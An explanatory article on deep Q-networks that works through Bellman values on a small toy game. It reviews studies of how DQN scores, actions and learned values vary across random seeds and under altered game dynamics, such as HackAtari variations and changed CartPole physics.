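# Why deep Q-networks give different values after small changes in the environment or the training run

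## What does a deep Q-network learn, and what can vary between two of them?

A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that estimates how much reward an agent will collect if it takes a given action now and acts well afterwards. It is a method of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error from numerical rewards, without examples of correct actions. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues at DeepMind, 2013) introduced the method and applied it to seven Atari 2600 games. Using the same network design and training settings for every game, DQN beat all earlier learning programs on six games and a human expert on three.

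*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes DQN's many successors as a series of repairs to its weaknesses, such as a tendency to overestimate values and a crude way of exploring. The core of the method is still used, for example in *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026), which builds on the same equation and the same kind of training target.

Two DQNs trained on the same game will generally give different values for the same screen, even if only the random numbers drawn during training differ. Slightly changing the game can also change the values. To judge whether any of these differences is a mistake, we first need to know what the correct value is.

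### A small game and its true values

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) works through a game small enough to solve by hand. The game has three squares in a column, numbered 1 to 3 from the top, with one exit above square 1 and another below square 3. The agent moves up or down one square at a time. Leaving by the lower exit earns a reward of 1, and every other move earns 0.

The square where the agent stands is the *state*, and the two moves are the *actions*. The *dynamics* are the probabilities of each next state, given the current state and action. In this game, each action in a given state has only one possible result, so moving down from square 2 always leads to square 3. A *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions, such as "always go down" or "toss a coin".

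The *return* is the sum of future rewards, with later rewards weighted less by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ between 0 and 1:

$$G = r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \gamma^2 r_3 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that walks straight down from square 1 earns its reward on the third move, for a return of $0.9^2 = 0.81$. The *true value* $q_\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy $\pi$ from then on. It depends on the policy as well as the state and action. From square 1, the expected return is 0.81 for an agent that always goes down, but only about 0.17 for one that tosses a coin at every move, because it often exits at the top.

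The values of neighbouring states constrain each other, and the Bellman equation says how. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook on the subject, derives it from the definition of the return. For the action values of a fixed policy it reads:

$$q_\pi(s,a) = \sum_{s',r} p(s',r \mid s,a)\Big[r + \gamma \sum_{a'} \pi(a' \mid s')\, q_\pi(s',a')\Big]$$

Here $p(s',r \mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with reward $r$, and $\pi(a' \mid s')$ is the probability that the policy then picks action $a'$. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the policy's next action, averaged over the possible outcomes.

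The *optimal value* $q_*(s,a)$ is the highest true value that any policy could achieve. Its Bellman equation has a maximum where the other has an average over the policy's next actions:

$$q_*(s,a) = \sum_{s',r} p(s',r \mid s,a)\Big[r + \gamma \max_{a'} q_*(s',a')\Big]$$

An action is now worth its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the best action available in the next state. For the three squares the solution is:

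| Square | Up | Down |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 1.00 |

Moving up from square 2 is a mistake, but its value is still as high as 0.73 because the value is defined for an agent that acts perfectly after the first move. The mistake therefore only leads to a detour.

A finite game has exactly one set of optimal values, $q_*$, even if it has many optimal policies. Two DQNs trained on the same game therefore approximate the same $q_*$, and wherever their values differ, at least one of them is inaccurate. A network's values can differ from $q_*$ and still match the return from its own suboptimal policy, so anyone comparing them with the true values has to specify which true values they mean.

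### The training loop

A table of values is enough for three squares. Q-learning, the older algorithm that DQN is based on, fills in this table from experience. Murphy notes that it provably converges to the optimal values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the step sizes shrink in the right way. In the long run, then, the random numbers used in training don't affect the values it learns.

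An Atari game has far too many states for a table, so DQN uses a neural network $Q(s,a;\theta)$ with weights $\theta$. The input is the last four screen images, shrunk to 84 by 84 grey pixels, and the output is one number for each action, called its *learned value* or Q-value. The convergence proof for tables does not apply to these learned values.

Training repeats this loop millions of times:

1. The agent acts. With probability $\varepsilon$ it takes a random action, and otherwise it takes the action with the highest learned value. Mnih and colleagues lowered $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 0.1 over the first million frames.
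2. The agent stores the transition $(s, a, r, s')$ in a replay memory, which holds the most recent million or so.
3. The algorithm draws a random *minibatch* from that memory, typically 32 transitions.
4. For each transition it computes a target, $y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a';\theta^-)$, where $\theta^-$ are the weights of the *target network*, an older copy of the network. If the game ended on that move, the target is just $r$.
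5. It takes a gradient step, a small change to $\theta$ that reduces the squared error $(y - Q(s,a;\theta))^2$ averaged over the minibatch.
6. Every so often it copies $\theta$ into $\theta^-$.

A 2015 version of the algorithm added the periodically copied target network. The target in step 4 roughly approximates the right-hand side of the optimality equation, using one observed outcome instead of the average over outcomes and a learned value instead of the true one. Training an estimate towards a target that itself contains an estimate is called *bootstrapping*.

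Suppose a half-trained DQN is playing the column game, and the minibatch contains a move down from square 2 to square 3 with reward 0. In square 3 the target network gives 0.70 for up and 0.95 for down. The target is $0 + 0.9 \times 0.95 = 0.855$. The network being trained gives 0.60 for the move, so the error is 0.255 and the squared error about 0.065. In a table, a step size of 0.1 would raise the entry from 0.60 to 0.6255. In a network the step is

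$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,\big(y - Q(s,a;\theta)\big)\,\nabla_\theta Q(s,a;\theta),$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and the gradient $\nabla_\theta Q$ gives the direction in weight space that raises this particular value fastest. The same weights serve the other squares too, so their values generally shift as well.

The target in this example is 0.855, below the move's true optimal value of 0.90, because the target network estimates the value of the last step as 0.95 instead of 1. A second DQN whose target network estimated that value as 1.10 would compute a target of 0.99 from the same transition.

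Errors of this kind can get very large. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018) detected them without knowing the true values. If every reward lies between −1 and 1 and $\gamma$ is 0.99, no true value can exceed $1 + 0.99 + 0.99^2 + \dots = 100$. They trained many DQN variants on 57 Atari games and recorded the largest learned value in each run. Among the variants that bootstrapped without a target network or any correction for overestimation, 61% of runs exceeded 100. Estimates often rose above a million before falling back to a plausible size. Target networks made such large estimates much rarer.

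### One state, three actions

When a trained DQN plays, the agent only ever compares the values within a state. The *greedy policy* takes the action with the highest learned value. The *action gap* is the difference between the highest and second-highest values, and it tells how much error the choice can absorb. The *value level* is the overall height of the values in the state, for which the mean over actions will do here. Take three made-up networks looking at the same screen:

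| Network | Left | Stay | Right | Greedy action | Action gap | Value level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 4.7 | 5.1 | Right | 0.4 | 4.6 |
| B | 14.0 | 14.7 | 15.1 | Right | 0.4 | 14.6 |
| C | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.8 | Stay | 0.2 | 4.6 |

A and B choose the same actions even though their Q-values differ by 10 on every action, while A and C choose different actions even though their Q-values never differ by more than 0.3. Pairs like A and B can arise in practice because adding the same amount to every action's value doesn't change the greedy choice. Some DQN variants, such as the "dueling" design that Murphy describes, have one output for the value of the state and separate outputs for how each action compares, and add them to get the Q-values.

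### Where chance enters, and what a change in dynamics is

Nagarajan, Warnell and Stone (2018), in *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, set out to write a DQN program that would give exactly the same result every time. To do so they had to find every place where chance gets in:

- The initial weights of the network are random.
- Exploration is random, both in when the agent departs from the greedy action and in what it does then.
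- The minibatches are random draws from the replay memory.
- The environment may be random. The newer version of the standard Atari test suite has "sticky actions": with probability 0.25 the game repeats the agent's previous action and ignores the new one. In the older, deterministic version, DQN agents began each game with a random number of do-nothing moves.
- Graphics processors add up numbers in parallel. The order of addition can vary from one execution to the next, and with it the rounding in the last digits.

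A *seed*, the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, controls most of the items on this list, but the graphics processor needs a separate setting. When Nagarajan and colleagues fixed everything on the list, repeated runs on one machine had identical network weights at every check during training. The same program with the same seeds produced a different learning curve on another machine.

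A rounding difference can matter because a DQN's training data come from its own play, whereas in ordinary supervised learning the data stay the same whatever the network does. Mnih and colleagues give the example of an agent whose best action switches from left to right, after which its training data come mostly from the right-hand side instead of the left. The replay memory reduces this effect by mixing in older experience, but two runs that differ slightly early on can still collect different experience and then learn from it, which can lead to large differences in score. In *Performance Variation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Tanaka and Mahmood (2026) found such differences between identically configured DQN runs on some of the five Atari games they tested.

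A change in dynamics alters the rule that determines what follows each action. Sticky actions with probability 0.25 make each playthrough different under a fixed rule, but raising the probability to 0.30 changes the rule itself. Lengthening the pole in the classic task of balancing a pole on a moving cart also changes the rule, since a longer pole tips more slowly and the same push leads to a different next angle. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* counts anything the agent cannot change at will as part of the environment, so a new opponent also changes the dynamics.

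If each move in the column game has a 10% chance of slipping and going the opposite way, the optimal values for moving down fall from 0.81, 0.90 and 1.00 to about 0.69, 0.85 and 0.98. Down is still the best move everywhere. But a network that outputs exactly the old values is now wrong on all three, even though its weights haven't changed.

### Scores, actions and learned values

Experimenters can compare two DQNs by their scores, actions or learned values. Most published comparisons use scores, but they measure them in different ways. Tanaka and Mahmood average the return over every episode of a training run, including the early ones, when the agent plays poorly. Nagarajan and colleagues pause training at intervals and let the greedy policy play 100 episodes. Neither score is on the same scale as a Q-value. An Atari score is the undiscounted sum of the game's points, whereas Mnih and colleagues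 trained their networks on discounted rewards and counted every gain as 1 and every loss as −1, regardless of size.

*The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (Schaul, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) measures the difference in actions between two greedy policies as the fraction of states in which they pick different actions, weighted by how often each state comes up. The weights matter a good deal. Suppose two networks both choose to go down from squares 2 and 3 of the column game, but only one chooses to go down from square 1. They agree in two of the three states. If play starts in square 1, one agent leaves at the top with no reward and the other collects the reward. If play starts in square 2, neither agent visits square 1, and their scores are identical.

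Two networks with exactly the same values in every state would choose the same greedy actions (ties aside) and so have the same expected score. Real comparisons show only that the values are close, or that the actions match in most of the sampled states, and two networks that match closely on one measure can still differ greatly on another.

Even exact agreement on greedy actions does not imply similar values. A and B share a greedy action, but their values differ by 10. Equal scores do not imply equal actions either. Schaul and colleagues found that late in a single training run, after an agent's score had stopped changing, one further update still changed the greedy action in about 5% of states. One of their games was Pong, where the agent's play was by then arguably optimal.

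## How much do results differ when only the random seed changes?

Tanaka and Mahmood trained DQN 100 times on each of five Atari games (BattleZone, Double Dunk, Name This Game, Phoenix and Q*bert), changing only the random seed between runs. They did the same with Rainbow, a successor that combines several later improvements to DQN. Each run lasted 50 million steps, with sticky actions at the usual probability of 0.25. They measured scores, not actions or learned values.

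Each run gets a single number, its average score over all its episodes, so every game yields 100 numbers per algorithm. Tanaka and Mahmood take the gap between the 95th and the 5th percentile of these numbers and divide it by the length of the game's scoring scale:

$$\text{spread} = \frac{U^{(95)} - U^{(5)}}{M - m}$$

Here $U^{(95)}$ and $U^{(5)}$ are the scores that 95% and 5% of runs fall below, and $M$ and $m$ are the top and bottom of the scale. On Phoenix, for example, the scale goes from −0.11 to 4.41, where 0 is random play and 1 is human play. A spread of 17.4% on that scale would be about 0.8, or four fifths of the gap between random and human play.

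The averages over the five games, in percent of the scale, were:

| | DQN, whole run | DQN, last 500,000 steps | Rainbow, whole run | Rainbow, last 500,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95th percentile | 28.44 | 31.78 | 63.15 | 81.52 |
| Median | 23.24 | 20.94 | 56.71 | 71.78 |
| 5th percentile | 11.05 | 8.15 | 48.84 | 60.70 |
| Spread | 17.39 | 23.63 | 14.31 | 20.81 |

DQN's spread was 17.4% of the scale over the whole of training and 23.6% at the end. Tanaka and Mahmood conclude that the two algorithms vary about equally, which is true in percentage points, but Rainbow scores much higher, so its spread is smaller relative to its score. At the end of training, DQN's spread was larger than its median score, while Rainbow's was less than a third of its median. Training a single DQN agent on these games is therefore much riskier than training a single Rainbow agent, which will probably turn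 out decent, since even Rainbow's near-worst runs beat DQN's near-best.

For comparison, Tanaka and Mahmood also trained three supervised image models 100 times each, two that classify pictures and one that locates objects in them. The largest spread they found for any of these models was 5%, which they adopted as a rule of thumb for an acceptable level. DQN's spread is three to five times that. The comparison is rough because a classifier's accuracy and a game score are different kinds of quantity.

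### Why a standard error hides the spread

Many papers report the mean score over a handful of runs, with a standard error. The standard error is the standard deviation of the runs' scores divided by the square root of the number of runs. It estimates how far the measured mean is likely to be from the mean of infinitely many runs. It therefore shrinks as runs are added, even when scores vary widely between runs.

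Suppose 70 of 100 runs learn a task and score 800, and the other 30 fail and score 0. The mean is 560 and the standard error is about 37, so a plot of the mean with one standard error on either side would show a narrow band from 523 to 597. No run scored near that band. With 10,000 runs and the same failure rate, the standard error would fall below 4, but a single new run would still have a 30% chance of failing.

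The standard deviation does better, but it can also mislead. Here it is about 367, so the range within one standard deviation of the mean is 193 to 927. That range leaves out all the failed runs and includes scores that no run reached. The range from the 5th to the 95th percentile, 0 to 800, matches the scores the runs actually got.

Tanaka and Mahmood found a real case much like this one when they trained PPO, a method that adjusts the policy directly, to swing up a pendulum. About 30% of the runs failed, and these fell outside the band of one standard deviation around the mean. Across 59 simulated robot tasks, they also tested whether the scores of PPO and a second method, SAC, followed a bell curve. The scores were compatible with a bell curve in only about 32% of cases.

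Results from methods based on Q-values can split in the same way. In a simulated gene-therapy task, *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) plots the final returns of 50 seeds. One variant of Q-learning has a dense cluster of low returns and a broad band of higher ones, and 16 of its seeds ended up completing the key step of the task at most 15% of the time. DQN's returns don't split this way in that experiment, but they vary widely around their mean.

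Percentiles also have weaknesses. If 4% of runs fail completely, the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile may not show it. Tanaka and Mahmood accept this limitation so that one freak run cannot determine the result, and they concede that the choice of a 90% range has no theoretical basis. Percentiles also need many runs. If the true failure rate is 30%, a set of five runs will include no failures about one time in six.

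### Earlier experiments

Many earlier papers nevertheless used only five runs, which can be misleading. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) used TRPO, a relative of PPO, to train a simulated two-legged runner, HalfCheetah, ten times with identical settings and different seeds. They divided the runs into two groups of five and averaged the scores in each group. The two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms, and the difference was statistically significant (p = 0.0016). There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and some produce larger differences than others, so the experiment shows that such a difference can arise by chance but not how often it does.

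Nagarajan and colleagues tested which source of randomness in DQN's training matters most. They started from their fully deterministic program, let one source vary at a time, and trained five networks on Breakout for each. The last two columns of the table below give the standard deviation of the scores as a percentage of their mean, first for the networks at the end of training and then for the best network found during each run.

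| What varied | Mean final score | Spread, final networks | Spread, best networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 146.7 | 0% | 0% |
| Rounding on the graphics processor | 126.5 | 12.4% | 6.2% |
| Minibatches | 132.8 | 6.7% | 21.5% |
| Exploration | 126.9 | 16.9% | 11.4% |
| Initial weights | 108.6 | 43.6% | 23.6% |
| Sticky actions | 29.0 | 37.7% | 26.0% |

The five networks that differed only in rounding started from the same weights, explored with the same random numbers and played a deterministic game. They had identical experiences for tens of thousands of steps, until the rounding differences became large enough to change an action. By the end, their scores varied by 12%. In every group except the deterministic one, the spread grew during training. Nagarajan and colleagues attribute this largely to the feedback between an agent's play and its training data, which they call a cascading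 effect.

The ranking of the sources is much less certain. Minibatches rank last among the final networks but near the middle among the best ones, mainly because one of the five runs peaked at a score above 200. For the final networks, the difference between initial weights and rounding was significant at the lenient 10% level, but Nagarajan and colleagues found no significant difference between initial weights and exploration. These results all come from one game.

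They also noticed that the deterministic agent's score from a fixed starting position rose and fell sharply between evaluations 250,000 steps apart. Part of the difference between two final scores may therefore come from when training stopped. The basic finding is easy to repeat with other methods. In *GzDRL* (2026), five PPO runs with the same seed on a simulated hovering task produced learning curves that coincided, while the curves from five runs with different seeds spread apart.

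A trained agent's score can also vary from one game to the next. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained agents with ten seeds on each of five Atari games and had every trained agent play 100 games. They used three methods that learn a policy directly (A2C, ACKTR and PPO2) and left out DQN because it took too long to train. On Q*bert, the scores of individual A2C agents had two peaks, so the same agent did well in some games and badly in others. The mean, about 2,425, was among the least common scores. The other two methods did not show this pattern on Q*bert, so the game itself was probably not the cause. On Space Invaders, two peaks appeared only when Clary and colleagues pooled the scores from all ten seeds, which suggests that the agents differed from one another.

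These two kinds of variation need separating before anyone can blame the seed. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, do this with a short calculation. If $R$ runs each play $S$ test episodes, the variance of the overall mean is

$$\frac{1}{R}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{within}}}{S}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{between}}$ is the variance of the runs' true average scores and $\sigma^2_{\text{within}}$ is the variance of one agent's score from episode to episode. Take an agent whose scores have a standard deviation of 100 points. Averaged over 100 episodes, luck in play moves its result by about 10 points, and over ten episodes by about 32. More test episodes reduce this part, but they do nothing about the first term. Only more training runs can pin that down.

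### Are the tasks too sensitive?

The seed may matter so much because the tasks give reward only for a very specific way of acting. If so, a run that missed it early would never recover, and small differences between policies would produce large differences in score.

Bjorck and colleagues tested this idea in continuous control, using an actor-critic method instead of DQN. In this method, one network (the actor) chooses actions and another (the critic) estimates their value. The agents took camera images as input and moved simulated bodies by choosing forces on the joints. From 21 tasks, the researchers picked the five on which earlier runs had varied most relative to their mean, and trained agents with 40 seeds on each.

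One experiment tested how exact an agent's actions need to be in each task. At every time step, it replaced a well-trained policy's action with a random one with probability $p$, using ten policies per task and raising $p$ from 0 to 1. The score declined gradually on all five tasks, whereas it should have collapsed at a small $p$ if a task needed exact actions.

This is decent evidence that over-sensitive environments don't explain the differences in results on those tasks. I am less confident that it applies to DQN on Atari, where the agent picks from a short list of buttons and may not have a nearly right action available.

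Random slips are also mild errors because the agent returns to the good policy after one step, whereas a badly trained network can make the same mistake every time it reaches a certain state.

Bjorck and colleagues then tested whether some runs do worse because they start from unlucky weights. They trained pairs of agents that shared their initial weights and first experience but no other random choices. If some starting points were better than others, the two scores in a pair should have been correlated, but the correlation was close to zero. Nagarajan and colleagues, however, saw the largest spread in final results when they varied the initial weights. The two findings are compatible if changing the initial weights is enough to alter the course of a run but doesn't determine how well it ends up performing.

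Much of the variance came from a small number of runs that failed early and never recovered. On a walking task, the baseline agents averaged 769 points with a standard deviation of 350. The actor passes its output through a squashing function that keeps every action between −1 and 1. In the failed runs, the inputs to this function were so large that the actions stayed at the limits. The function is almost flat there and its gradient is close to zero, so the actor could hardly learn. Three changes to the training, including one that keeps the network's last layer of features at a fixed length, raised the average to 964 and reduced the standard deviation to 6. Across all 21 tasks, a version with two further changes cut the average standard deviation by more than a factor of three.

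So a large spread between seeds is not inevitable in reinforcement learning. However, this fix may not work for other methods. DQN has no separate actor or squashed actions, so it cannot fail in exactly this way. Even among methods with an actor, Tanaka and Mahmood found that similar normalization narrowed the spread for PPO but left it mostly unchanged for SAC.

### Comparing actions and values state by state

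All the results so far concern scores. Fewer studies put two trained agents in the same state and compare what they do.

Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, compared policies trained with different random seeds on 18 continuous-control tasks, using ten seeds for each task. For every pair of runs, they compared the probabilities that the two policies assigned to actions in states the trained agents visit. Ordinary training gave high returns, but the policies from different seeds differed greatly. In one task, three policies controlled a simulated cheetah that had to run from the same starting position. One began with a small hop, another walked, and the third made a medium-sized hop followed by a larger jump.

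Hussing and colleagues' main measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is 0 for identical policies and has no upper limit. It can exaggerate differences between policies with little randomness. For two bell curves with the same standard deviation $\sigma$ and centres $d$ apart, it equals $d^2/(2\sigma^2)$. Two policies whose preferred actions differ by only 0.1 would have a divergence of 50 if each had a standard deviation of 0.01. Their second measure, the distance between the chosen actions, is therefore stronger evidence. That distance also dropped substantially when they trained the agents with a method designed to make runs more alike.

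For Atari, some of the evidence on whether seeds choose different actions is indirect. *An Unsupervised Video Game Playstyle Metric via State Discretization* (2021) compares how agents act in states they have in common to identify which agent played a given set of games. For each of seven games, the 20 candidates were five seeds each of DQN, Rainbow and two other relatives of DQN. *Playstyle and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) uses the same setup and reports that the method works well even in games with little randomness. Identifying the right agent reliably requires telling apart seeds of the same algorithm, so those seeds must differ in their actions. *Replicable Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) measures agreement more directly, as the share of matching actions between seeds of a Q-network on Ms. Pac-Man and Breakout.

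Direct comparisons of learned values are rarer still. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (2017) describes DQNs trained on a single fixed set of 10,000 transitions. The seed affected only the initial weights and the choice of minibatches, yet the resulting Q-networks and policies were very different. These networks never collected their own data, so the cascading effect of different experience can enlarge the differences between runs but isn't needed to make them large. The numbers given with this finding are returns, though, so they don't measure how far apart the Q-values were.

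Bjorck and colleagues did record Q-values, averaged over training batches. On one task these averages swung wildly early in training and were much smoother when the critic's features had a fixed length. Such an average tracks the level of the values within a run, but two runs with the same average could still disagree about every state. Hussing and colleagues come closer to the comparison we want. They measured how much the Q-functions of separate runs disagree, to test whether two critics within one run could stand in for Q-functions from separate runs. But they used actor-critic agents in continuous control. None of these studies reports how much the Q-values of two DQNs typically differ on the same Atari screen when only the seed changes.

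## What happens to a trained agent when the environment's dynamics change slightly?

Researchers study changed dynamics with two experiments that are easy to confuse. In a *frozen test*, they train an agent in the original environment, then run it in the changed one with learning switched off. In a *retraining test*, they train a new agent from scratch in the changed environment and compare it with the agent trained in the original.

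A frozen network gives the same Q-values for the same screens even after the game's dynamics change. The change can still hurt the agent, either because familiar actions now lead to different states, which makes its Q-values out of date, or because the agent reaches states it never encountered in training. If the network is retrained in the changed environment, its Q-values can also change, partly because the true values have changed and partly because the new training run introduces different errors, as it would with a new seed.

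In the slippery version of the column game, a frozen agent and a retrained one both always choose to move down, so their scores are the same. An experimenter who looked only at scores would miss that the frozen agent's value for moving down from square 1 is now about 17% too high.

### Rewriting Atari games in memory

The source code of the Atari games isn't public, so *HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) changes the games by overwriting the console's memory while they run. In Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road, setting the ten memory cells that hold the cars' colours to 0 turns every car black. Other cells control how the cars move.

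Their best-known variation is "lazy enemy" Pong. In the normal game, the computer's paddle follows the ball up and down. In the variation, the paddle stands still after returning the ball until the agent hits it back. This should not make the game harder, since the agent still only has to reach the ball.

Delfosse and colleagues ran both kinds of test on PPO, the policy-learning method from the previous section, with three seeds and 10 million frames of training. These are some of the average scores:

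| Game and change | Original agent, original game | Frozen agent, changed game | Retrained agent, changed game | Random play, changed game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy enemy | 16.0 | −12.6 | 18.1 | −20.1 |
| Boxing, one arm disabled | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 | −10.8 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, other maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 | 135 |
| Space Invaders, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 | 109 |
| Kangaroo, no enemies | 1,838 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

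In the changed version of Pong, the frozen agent loses badly but the retrained one wins easily, so the new version can be learned. Delfosse and colleagues attribute the failure to the agent's learned shortcut of following the enemy's paddle, which normally shows where the ball is.

The retrained column also affects how to interpret some of the other drops. In Space Invaders, the frozen agent lost about a third of its original score, but it scored less than half as much as a retrained agent. In Kangaroo, the frozen agent's zero is much weaker evidence of a brittle policy than it seems, because PPO scored zero even when it trained on the variation. With no monkeys to punch, the agent apparently never found a reward to learn from.

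### Frozen DQN agents on 32 variations

*Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) used an enlarged HackAtari to test many more agents, including DQN, with their weights frozen. The 32 variations covered 17 games, and most were meant to make the game easier or leave its difficulty unchanged. The agents had trained on 200 million frames of the original games, with sticky actions. Each result is the average of the middle half of the scores from 30 episodes.

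DQN's score fell on 27 of the 32 variations, and by more than half on 22 of them. The table shows results on some of the variations for DQN and two related algorithms. M-DQN adds a reward term that keeps the policy from becoming too deterministic, and i-DQN learns a chain of value functions, each of which is the target for the next.

| Game and change | DQN | M-DQN | i-DQN |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Colours only** | | | |
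| Boxing, player red | 92 → −2 | 95 → −2 | 96 → −2 |
| Breakout, all blocks red | 123 → 144 | 284 → 261 | 259 → 103 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 284 → 15 | 259 → 8 |
| Freeway, all cars black | 27 → 10 | 34 → 25 | 33 → 26 |
| River Raid, new colours | 14,030 → 439 | 15,340 → 234 | 11,251 → 379 |
| **Dynamics** | | | |
| Pong, lazy enemy | 19 → −15 | 20 → −16 | 19 → −18 |
| Freeway, all cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 34 → 0.4 | 33 → 0 |
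| Freeway, cars stopped at the edge | 27 → 6 | 34 → 40 | 33 → 0 |
| Frostbite, ice floes still and aligned | 5,431 → 198 | 8,349 → 28 | 6,198 → 0 |
| Star Gunner, flying enemies still | 59,269 → 235,031 | 63,181 → 190,569 | 55,411 → 68,684 |

The colour changes do not alter the game's rules, so the true value of every situation stays the same. When a score collapses after a colour change, as it does in Boxing and River Raid, it must be because the network handles unfamiliar images badly. These drops are as large as many of those under changed dynamics, so the average over all 32 variations is a poor guide to how much a change in dynamics lowers scores.

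Even the changes in the dynamics rows also affect the agent's input. When all the cars stop, the agent's four stacked images of the road show no traffic moving, which it would rarely have seen in training. In lazy-enemy Pong, every object looks normal, but the ball and the enemy's paddle appear in unusual combinations. We therefore can't tell from a lower score whether the agent failed because its values were out of date or because the input was unfamiliar.

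Some simplifications raise an agent's score. With still targets in Star Gunner, DQN's score roughly quadrupled, presumably because its existing behavior worked even better. The Freeway variation with cars stopped at the edge raised M-DQN's score from 34 to 40 but cut DQN's from 27 to 6, though both had learned the same game with the same network design. Some of that difference could come from the particular training runs. Blüml and colleagues mention three trained agents in one place and three evaluation seeds in another, and three is a small sample in either case, given how much DQN's results vary from seed to seed.

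Blüml and colleagues also tested people recruited online (the paper reports both 128 and 134 participants). Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, then played it for 15 minutes and its variation for another 15. People scored higher on the variation in 13 of the 15 games. They did slightly worse on Bank Heist, where the variation adds police cars that chase the player, and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze. Most of the deep agents' scores fell steeply on these games.

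People clearly coped better than the agents, but the gap would have looked smaller on a random set of changes. Blüml and colleagues picked these 15 variations because most agents did worse on them and the researchers expected people not to. People always played the variation last, when they had practised the most, and no comparison group kept playing the original. They could also learn during the test, which the frozen agents could not.

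### Changing the physics by degrees

Atari variations usually can't be adjusted by degrees, but in CartPole, the pole-balancing task, experimenters can change one physical quantity as little as they like. *Deep Robust Kalman Filter* (2017) describes testing Double DQN, a version of DQN that corrects for overestimated values, on changed settings without further training. The agent did well with the 0.5-metre pole and 1.5-kilogram cart it had trained on, but it was brittle when tested with poles of 0.2 to 1.4 metres and carts of 0.1 to 7 kilograms. Those ranges go far beyond a slight change, so we can't infer from this result how the agent would do with a pole that is 5% longer.

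Much subtler changes can matter too. *Can Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control Generalize Across Physics Engines?* (2020) reports tests of frozen DQN agents on CartPole in three simulators, which nominally run the same task but compute the motion differently. Agents trained in PyBullet did poorly in the other two. Agents trained in ODE did nearly as well on average in OpenAI Gym's version, but with large differences between seeds. Whether a DQN still performs well in a new simulator may therefore depend on which training run produced it.

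These tests all measured scores with learning switched off. The results can be quite different if the agent keeps learning. In *Reactive Exploration to Cope with Non-Stationarity in Lifelong Reinforcement Learning* (2022), changing the strength of the push in CartPole caused only minor instabilities in DQN and PPO agents that were still training. For a harder test, the experimenters reversed the controls and doubled the cart's mass and the pole's length.

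In *No More Pesky Hyperparameters*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2022) modified Acrobot, a two-part arm that has to swing itself upwards, by doubling the length and mass of its first part. A frozen policy learned on the original arm did worse on the modified arm than an agent that learned there from scratch. That agent's learning rate and other settings were chosen in advance using data from the original arm.

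Zhao and colleagues used Sarsa, a close relative of Q-learning, with a fixed set of hand-designed features instead of a deep network, so bad generalization by a deep network can't explain this failure. They also tested fitted Q-iteration, which learns action values from a fixed set of recorded moves, and its frozen policy did poorly on the new arm as well. That result is weaker evidence about changed dynamics, because the method had already done poorly on the original arm.

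### When training in the wrong environment helps

*The Indoor-Training Effect* (Bono, Madan and colleagues, 2024) reports many cases in which an agent trained in the test environment does worse there than one trained somewhere else, so retraining is not always the safe choice. The name comes from the idea that a tennis player might prepare better for a windy match by practising indoors.

They wrote small grid versions of Pac-Man, Pong and Breakout, simple enough for a program to list every state and the probability of every transition. To make a noisy version, they add a random number to each probability and rescale:

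$$p'_{ij} = \frac{|S|\,p_{ij} + \delta_{ij}}{|S| + \sum_k \delta_{ik}}$$

Here $p_{ij}$ is the original probability that a given action leads from state $i$ to state $j$, $|S|$ is the number of states, and $\delta_{ij}$ is a draw from a bell curve centred on 0. The curve's standard deviation is 0.1 in the low-noise setting and 0.5 in the high-noise setting. Each game uses new draws.

Under the formula, the game can jump to states that no legal move could reach. However, half of the draws are negative and would give these jumps a negative probability, which is impossible. If we count negative draws as 0, the average draw is $0.4$ times the standard deviation, and the number of states cancels out. About 4% of moves under low noise, and about 17% under high noise, would then end in an essentially arbitrary state. This is an unusual kind of disturbance because it occasionally sends the game to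 an unrelated state instead of slightly changing where a move ends.

Bono and colleagues compared agents trained without noise and agents trained with it, testing both in the noisy game. They used 60 environments: 33 of Pac-Man, 18 of Pong and 9 of Breakout. These differed in layout, noise level and the behaviour of the ghosts or the opposing paddle. The main experiments used Q-learning and Sarsa with tables of values, 1,000 training episodes and 500 agents per condition.

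On one Pac-Man layout, agents trained without noise outperformed those trained with noise at both noise levels, with both algorithms and two ways of exploring. In Pong and Breakout, the agents trained without noise did as well or better. The effect also appeared with a more natural change, when agents trained against randomly moving ghosts outperformed agents trained against teleporting ghosts, even when tested against teleporting ghosts. In some Pac-Man games, however, the agents trained in the test environment did better. The differences were statistically significant, but with 500 agents per condition, even a small difference would be significant.

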